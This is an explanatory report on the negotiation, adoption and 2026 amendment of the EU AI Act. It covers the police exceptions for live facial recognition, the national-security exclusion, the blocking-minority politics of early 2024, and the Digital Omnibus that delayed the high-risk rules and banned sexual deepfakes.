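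For recorded footage, the negotiators adopted an idea from Spain's October note. If police have a picture of an unknown robber, they can compare it with a database without special approval. If they already have a suspect and want to trace that person through a city's recordings, they need approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours.

The list of offences for which police could use live identification changed several times. Spain proposed 16 in October and 13 on 24 November. Five days later, seven governments asked for more, and the December text had 19, adding computer crime, environmental crime, organised or armed robbery, arson, sabotage and trafficking in cultural goods. The European Commission's *Annex II* gives the final list of 16, which leaves out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.

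The December text would have let police look for any "natural person", which could include a witness, in connection with a listed offence. The final wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers only a person "suspected of having committed a criminal offence". In both versions, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Greece obtained much of what it wanted through Recital 19, under which prisons and border control areas are not publicly accessible spaces. The ban on live identification therefore does not apply there, but the systems used for it still have to meet the high-risk rules.

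According to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans on live identification, biometric categorisation and individual risk assessment for law enforcement are based on the EU's treaty article on data protection. They do not bind the Danish police, because Denmark has an opt-out from EU justice policy. Ireland has a similar but more limited opt-out.

### An example: face recognition at a street festival

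Suppose police believe that a man they suspect of armed robbery will attend a street festival, and they want to scan the crowd for him. The Act bans such live identification, and an exception can apply only if their country has already passed a law permitting it for this purpose and this offence.

If there is such a law, the final text, which the Council of the European Union (2024) published, sets further conditions:

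1. The purpose must fall under one of the exceptions. Armed robbery is on the list, but the robbery must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country. A general wish to spot troublemakers would not qualify.
2. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in the EU database. In an emergency they can register it later.
3. A court, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, must approve the use in advance and limit it to the time, place and people strictly necessary. In an emergency the police can start first, but must apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete all data and results.
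4. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the man they are looking for, and nobody may take a decision that harms him legally on the basis of a match alone.
5. The police must notify two authorities of the use, one that supervises AI systems and one responsible for data protection. These report to the Commission every year.

Two officers must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it, but a member state can waive this for police in national law if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

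Some of these conditions are stricter than those in the Council's December text, which gave police 48 hours to apply in an emergency and also let them postpone the rights assessment. But the Council's text was stricter about who could approve the use, allowing only a court to do so. It would also have given the Commission an explicit duty to oversee live identification in the member states, which the final article does not include. Even under these conditions, the cameras scan the faces of everyone at the festival.

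None of these conditions applies if the authorities use the same cameras and software exclusively for national security, for example to find a foreign agent. According to the end of Recital 24, in a copy published by the data protection firm DATUREX, this holds even for a system sold for civilian or police use. If police then use the system to look for the robber, the Act applies again. The Act does not define national security or create a procedure for checking a government's claim that a use serves it.

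### The national-security exclusion

Parliament rejected the Council's 2022 wording of the exclusion, so on 24 November 2023 the presidency proposed splitting it. Military and defence systems would remain outside the Act, and a separate sentence would protect the member states' powers over "public security or national security". Public security could have covered much ordinary police work. The December text omitted it, protecting only powers over national security and excluding systems used "exclusively for military or defence purposes".

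The second phrase of the final Article 2(3) reads "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The words "or national security" were added after December. The December text protected governments' powers, which left room to argue that a particular system used by an intelligence service still had to meet the Act's requirements, whereas the final Act excludes the system itself. The member states thus obtained more than their own presidency had asked for in December, although the word "exclusively", which they had removed in the general approach, remained.

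Maggiore and colleagues attribute this outcome largely to France. According to the minutes they obtained, France told Coreper on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence had to be maintained "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. An anonymous source in Parliament called the dispute "one of the toughest" and said Parliament had lost it. The wording of Article 2(3) supports the claim that Parliament lost, but the evidence that France led is weaker. On the day France spoke, Coreper unanimously approved a general approach that already contained the exclusion, so France was defending a position all 27 governments had accepted.

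The governments argue that the treaties leave national security to them. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Act's *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) cites this provision.

Critics reply that the EU Court of Justice has read this provision narrowly. In 2020 and 2022 it ruled on whether telecoms companies could keep customer data for security reasons. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that under these rulings, private companies remain subject to EU law when they take part in national security work. Governments must also justify any exception. The exemption in Article 2(3), by contrast, applies whatever type of entity carries out the work.

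The parallel with the telecoms cases is inexact because governments in those cases wanted to escape an EU law that already applied, whereas Parliament and the Council wrote the exclusion into the AI Act themselves. The rulings are more useful for deciding what counts as national security. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could freely watch climate protests by citing national security, but a court could decide that an ordinary protest does not threaten the state and that the Act therefore applies.

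Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer specialising in digital rights, expects the exemptions to have little effect in practice. He told the same journalists that it was wrong to conclude that "because there are exceptions then things are allowed", since national constitutions also protect fundamental rights. The Act supports this reading for ordinary policing, because its high-risk list, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, covers biometric systems only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". Governments remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights even in matters of national security.

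Legal protection of this kind has practical limits. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel pointed out that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people most affected by public-sector AI are often the least able to complain. To complain, they would also have to know that the authorities had used a system on them, which is unlikely in secret national-security work.

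### Registration, urgent use and EU databases

The general approach exempted police and border authorities from registering their high-risk systems. In October the presidency offered Parliament a choice between limited information in the public database and registration in a closed section. Parliament chose the closed section, which the final Act also uses. Only the Commission and certain national supervisors can see the entries, so a journalist or defence lawyer cannot use the database to find out which systems a police force has.

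The Council also defended an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk system before it has gone through the usual checks. Parliament wanted a judge to authorise such exceptions. The presidency said the Council could not accept this, and suggested restoring the Commission's power to review exceptions, which the general approach had deleted. The final Act contains both the emergency procedure and the Commission's review.

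The Act gives AI components of the EU's large databases for borders and policing a long transition period. These databases include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, and the Entry/Exit System, which records travellers from outside the EU. The Commission had wanted to exempt components already in use unless a later change in the law significantly altered them. Parliament wanted all of them to comply within four years of the Act's entry into force, by August 2028. In November 2023 the presidency proposed a 2030 deadline. Under the Act as adopted, components in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. The Act's bans apply to these databases without this delay, although Statewatch calls the arrangement a "total exemption" until 2030.

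## The rest of the deal, its approval in 2024 and its amendment in 2026

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, but officials still had to write much of the text. France, Germany and Italy would not endorse the agreement until they had seen the finished text.

### The remaining terms of December 2023

The Council and Parliament took their definition of AI largely from the OECD. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Unlike the Council's 2022 definition, it does not mention machine learning or any other technique. In the recitals, the Council kept its exclusion of software that runs on rules defined solely by people. The Commission had to write guidelines on borderline cases.

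By the end of October the negotiators had also reworked the filter that lets some systems listed in Annex III escape the high-risk rules. The Council's test had been whether a system's output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Article 6(3) of the final Act instead exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it only:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work a person has already completed;
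- detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing human review;
- prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The exemptions for other systems are close to the list that Estonia had asked for in 2022. They partly address Estonia's objection that providers cannot know how customers will use an output, because a provider does know what task it designed the system for. Providers still judge for themselves whether a system is exempt, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

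Parliament wanted organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. The Council accepted a "light version" of this duty, as the Belgian presidency called it in a January 2024 note to ambassadors (Council of the EU). The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer that buys recruitment software does not have to make the assessment. Organisations that do have to make it can leave out anything they have already examined under other laws, such as data protection law, and fill in a questionnaire based on a template from the AI Office.

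The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI. The AI Board kept the composition the Council had given it in 2022 but gained more coordinating tasks. It can give an opinion when independent scientists warn the AI Office about a model, but it cannot overrule the Office. In return for the police exceptions, the Council agreed that data protection authorities, or bodies meeting similar conditions, would supervise high-risk AI in policing.

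The highest fine rose to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, slightly above the 6.5% in the Council's last mandate. The fines for other breaches were slightly below the Council's position. For small and medium-sized firms, the final Act caps each fine at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage. A firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €700,000 for using a banned system, compared with €300,000 under the Council's 2022 text.

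The Council had wanted to give companies three years to prepare for most of the law, but the deal gave them two, with three only for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The bans would apply after six months and the rules for general-purpose models after twelve, though model developers could not be fined during the following year. Public authorities with high-risk systems already in use got a further four years to comply.

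### Why approval was in doubt

Shortly before Christmas, France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse the agreement in Coreper because they had not seen the final text. They also had reservations about the compromise itself, according to Cunningham's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*, an overview for the law firm Bird & Bird.

Germany has about 19% of the EU's population, France 15% and Italy 13%. Together they exceed the 35% needed to block a qualified majority, but the EU treaties also require a blocking minority to include at least four governments. If only these three had voted against the Act or abstained, which has the same effect, the other 24 states would have passed it while representing 53% of the population.

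| Governments refusing | Share of EU population | Could they block the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47% | No, a fourth government is missing |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria | 49% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 32% | No, their population is too small |

Any fourth government, even Malta's, would have been enough to stop the Act. Austria mattered because it had doubts of its own. It wanted stronger data protection and tighter limits on the police, whereas France and Germany wanted lighter rules for the most powerful models. The four governments would therefore have struggled to agree on what should replace the Act.

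### Belgium's text and the January leak

Belgium took over the presidency on 1 January 2024 and held a series of technical meetings to finish the text. It had little time, because Parliament needed to vote before the European elections in June. Governments received the draft on the afternoon of Sunday 21 January, and the Telecom working party was due to discuss it on Wednesday 24 January.

On Monday Luca Bertuzzi, the technology editor of the news site Euractiv, published the draft, citing the "massive public attention" to the law. The 892-page document had four columns, for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement. Laura Caroli, an adviser in Parliament, then posted a more readable version of 258 pages. Bertuzzi reported that national officials would not have time to analyse the whole text and would have to concentrate on the key articles.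 France was still considering whether it could assemble a blocking minority to win concessions on foundation models, according to a summary of his reporting by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

On 26 January, Belgium sent ambassadors its note asking them to endorse the whole text. In it, the presidency compared the compromise with the Council's mandate point by point, usually stressing how little it had conceded. It argued, for example, that the four-year transition for public authorities hardly differed from the Council's 2022 position. Under that position, existing systems had to comply only after a substantial modification, and the presidency thought almost all of them would be modified that much within four years.

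### How Germany and France came round

In Germany, the economy and justice ministries jointly led the negotiations, according to the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (2024). The digital minister, Volker Wissing, opposed the deal, and his party, the liberal FDP, wanted less stringent requirements. Germany usually abstains in the Council when the parties in its governing coalition cannot agree.

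Wissing announced on 30 January that Germany would support the Act after all. His spokesman said the ministry had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices, IAPP reported, citing Politico. A clarification could not have excluded such AI, since the Act expressly covers AI in medical devices that need an outside safety check. The German government later said that its advocacy had helped to limit the duties on general-purpose models and that it had proposed the rules on regulatory sandboxes.

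Germany's decision left France without a realistic way to block the Act. Even with Italy, Austria and Slovakia, which had asked for clearer definitions, France would have fallen short of 35%. It would have needed another large country, such as Spain or Poland.

The French government was the last to give in. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France obtained regular updates of the computing threshold for systemic-risk models, and a recital protecting business secrets when developers summarise their training data. A diplomat told Foo, a Reuters journalist, that the conditions would reduce the administrative burden on high-risk AI. The French economy ministry said, "We have been heard".

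France's gains in the text were modest. The duty to update the threshold and the protection of trade secrets were already in the draft Belgium had sent to ambassadors a week earlier, and a source told Agence Europe that few changes were made at the last minute. France may have secured these passages earlier in January, but it did not change which models counted as posing systemic risk.

Coreper approved the agreement unanimously on 2 February. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), the governments also gave the Commission several additional tasks, and Germany and France had specifically asked for action on practical questions. The deal thus left part of the dispute to be settled during the law's implementation. France also offered to host part of the AI Office.

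### Adoption and Austria's objections

Parliament adopted the text on 13 March 2024, and ministers did so on 21 May. Austria attached a written statement, which the secretariat circulated as the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Austria questioned whether a law on product markets should regulate policing, since the needs and risks in policing differ from those in business. It considered the exceptions for live facial recognition too wide, despite the added safeguards. It also wanted the Act to ban, in principle, the identification of people from recordings, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

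Austria's other main concern was sandboxes, in which companies may reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Austria called this a blanket permission and objected that people could not foresee such reuse. The final article, however, allows it only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain areas, such as health or transport safety, and only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. As Austria had pointed out, the article does not set stricter conditions for sensitive data. Austria also argued that sparing companies in sandboxes from fines conflicted with EU data protection law and with the independence of the authorities that enforce it.

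The statement did not change the law. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, but lawmakers put it on hold until they finished the AI Act. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

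### The 2025 proposal and the Council's mandate

The Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would show companies how to comply and the national bodies needed to supervise them were behind schedule. EU leaders had also been calling for less regulation since October 2024, in response to Enrico Letta's report on the single market and Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness.

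On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act. The high-risk rules would start only once the Commission had confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available, which could postpone them by up to 16 months. The proposal would also extend some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones and give the AI Office more powers.

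Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026. On 25 February governments told it that they wanted a quick agreement, and on 13 March Coreper adopted a mandate. The Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence* describes a text that broadly followed the Commission's proposal, with some important changes. The Council replaced the conditional start with fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, and added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

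The governments opposed two of the Commission's changes to the original Act. They restored the duty to register a system whose provider considers it exempt from the high-risk rules, and they insisted that companies may process sensitive personal data to detect bias only when strictly necessary. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), this addressed some of the concerns raised by the EU's data protection authorities. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* concluded that the text "puts the brakes on the Commission's ambitions".

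### The April revision and the deal of 7 May

Officials settled most of the remaining text in the three weeks after the first trilogue on 26 March. The hardest question was how to treat AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Annex I of the Act lists these laws in two sections. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, while AI requirements for products in Section B come mainly through the product laws. Parliament wanted to move everything from Section A to Section B.

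In a note of 17 April, the presidency told ambassadors that this had "no support in the Council" (Council of the EU). It argued that the move would largely exempt those products from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and fragment the law. As a compromise, it proposed narrowing the definition of a safety component and letting the Commission switch off requirements that duplicated a product law. It then asked governments how much further they were willing to go. The most generous of its four options included moving some laws, such as the one on machinery, to Section B.

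The second trilogue, on 28 April, failed, but the negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. The Council conceded on machinery but kept the other products in Section A.

| Disputed point | Council | Parliament | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in products with their own safety laws | Keep the high-risk rules directly applicable | Move all these laws to Section B | Move only machinery |
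| Deadline for adding machine-readable marks to content from existing AI systems | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 December 2027 | Earlier | 2 August 2027 |

Suppose a manufacturer sells a saw with a camera system that stops the blade when it detects a hand. Under the original Act, the manufacturer would have had to apply the high-risk requirements directly, alongside the EU's machinery law. The manufacturer now follows only the machinery law, to which the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI. How much protection the exemption removes therefore depends on the rules the Commission writes.

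The member states also gave up some control over the other products. The presidency had proposed that the Commission limit duplicated requirements through implementing acts, but the law published in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), provides for delegated acts, which need no vote by a committee of member states. The Council's press release on adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*, still describes them as implementing acts.

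Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to act against a system built on its provider's own general-purpose model if the AI Office did not. The Council had wanted to give the Office sole responsibility for such systems, except in areas such as policing, border control, the courts and finance. The final law keeps these exceptions.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The new ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, such as apps that "undress" people in photos. It can also cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. These precautions can include filters, training the model to refuse such requests, and monitoring for abuse. A person or company using a system breaks the ban only by deliberately using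 it to produce such images.

For images of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoons, for example. Such images are also lawful with consent, but consent does not make child sexual abuse material lawful. Governments wanted an exception to let police generate synthetic abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026).

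### Adoption and the argument over delay

Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June, and the Council adopted it without debate on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record no votes against and no abstentions, although they list both for other laws adopted that day. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

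Greece and Belgium recorded their regret that existing systems had four extra months to mark AI-generated content. Greece expressed "strong dissatisfaction" because it considered such marking important for trust in information and for democracy. Belgium made its support conditional on the deepfake ban. The Commission objected to the deadlines it was given. It had to decide by August 2027 which requirements duplicated product laws, and it feared being unable to respond to overlaps that appeared later.

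The lawmakers justified the delay by pointing to the missing standards and supervisory bodies, which they said had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without standards, a company selling a recruitment tool would have had to work out for itself how much testing for bias was enough, at the risk of a fine. The Council's fixed dates let such a company plan better than the Commission's conditional start would have. But the rules will not start sooner if the standards are finished early, and if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in 2027.

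Banks welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026), though from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The campaign group Finance Watch warned that someone refused a loan by a biased system might have no recourse or never learn of the decision, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. This warning is too sweeping, because EU data protection law already gives people rights over fully automated decisions. But the delay postpones by 16 months the AI Act's requirement that providers check such systems for bias before selling them. The same article reports that 127 civil society organisations and trade unions had called on the Commission to drop its omnibus plans.

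Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the law from the opposite side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels only gained time. Her description of the changes fits the stand-alone systems in Annex III fairly well, since their main requirements remain and only start later. It is less true of products, because the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component.
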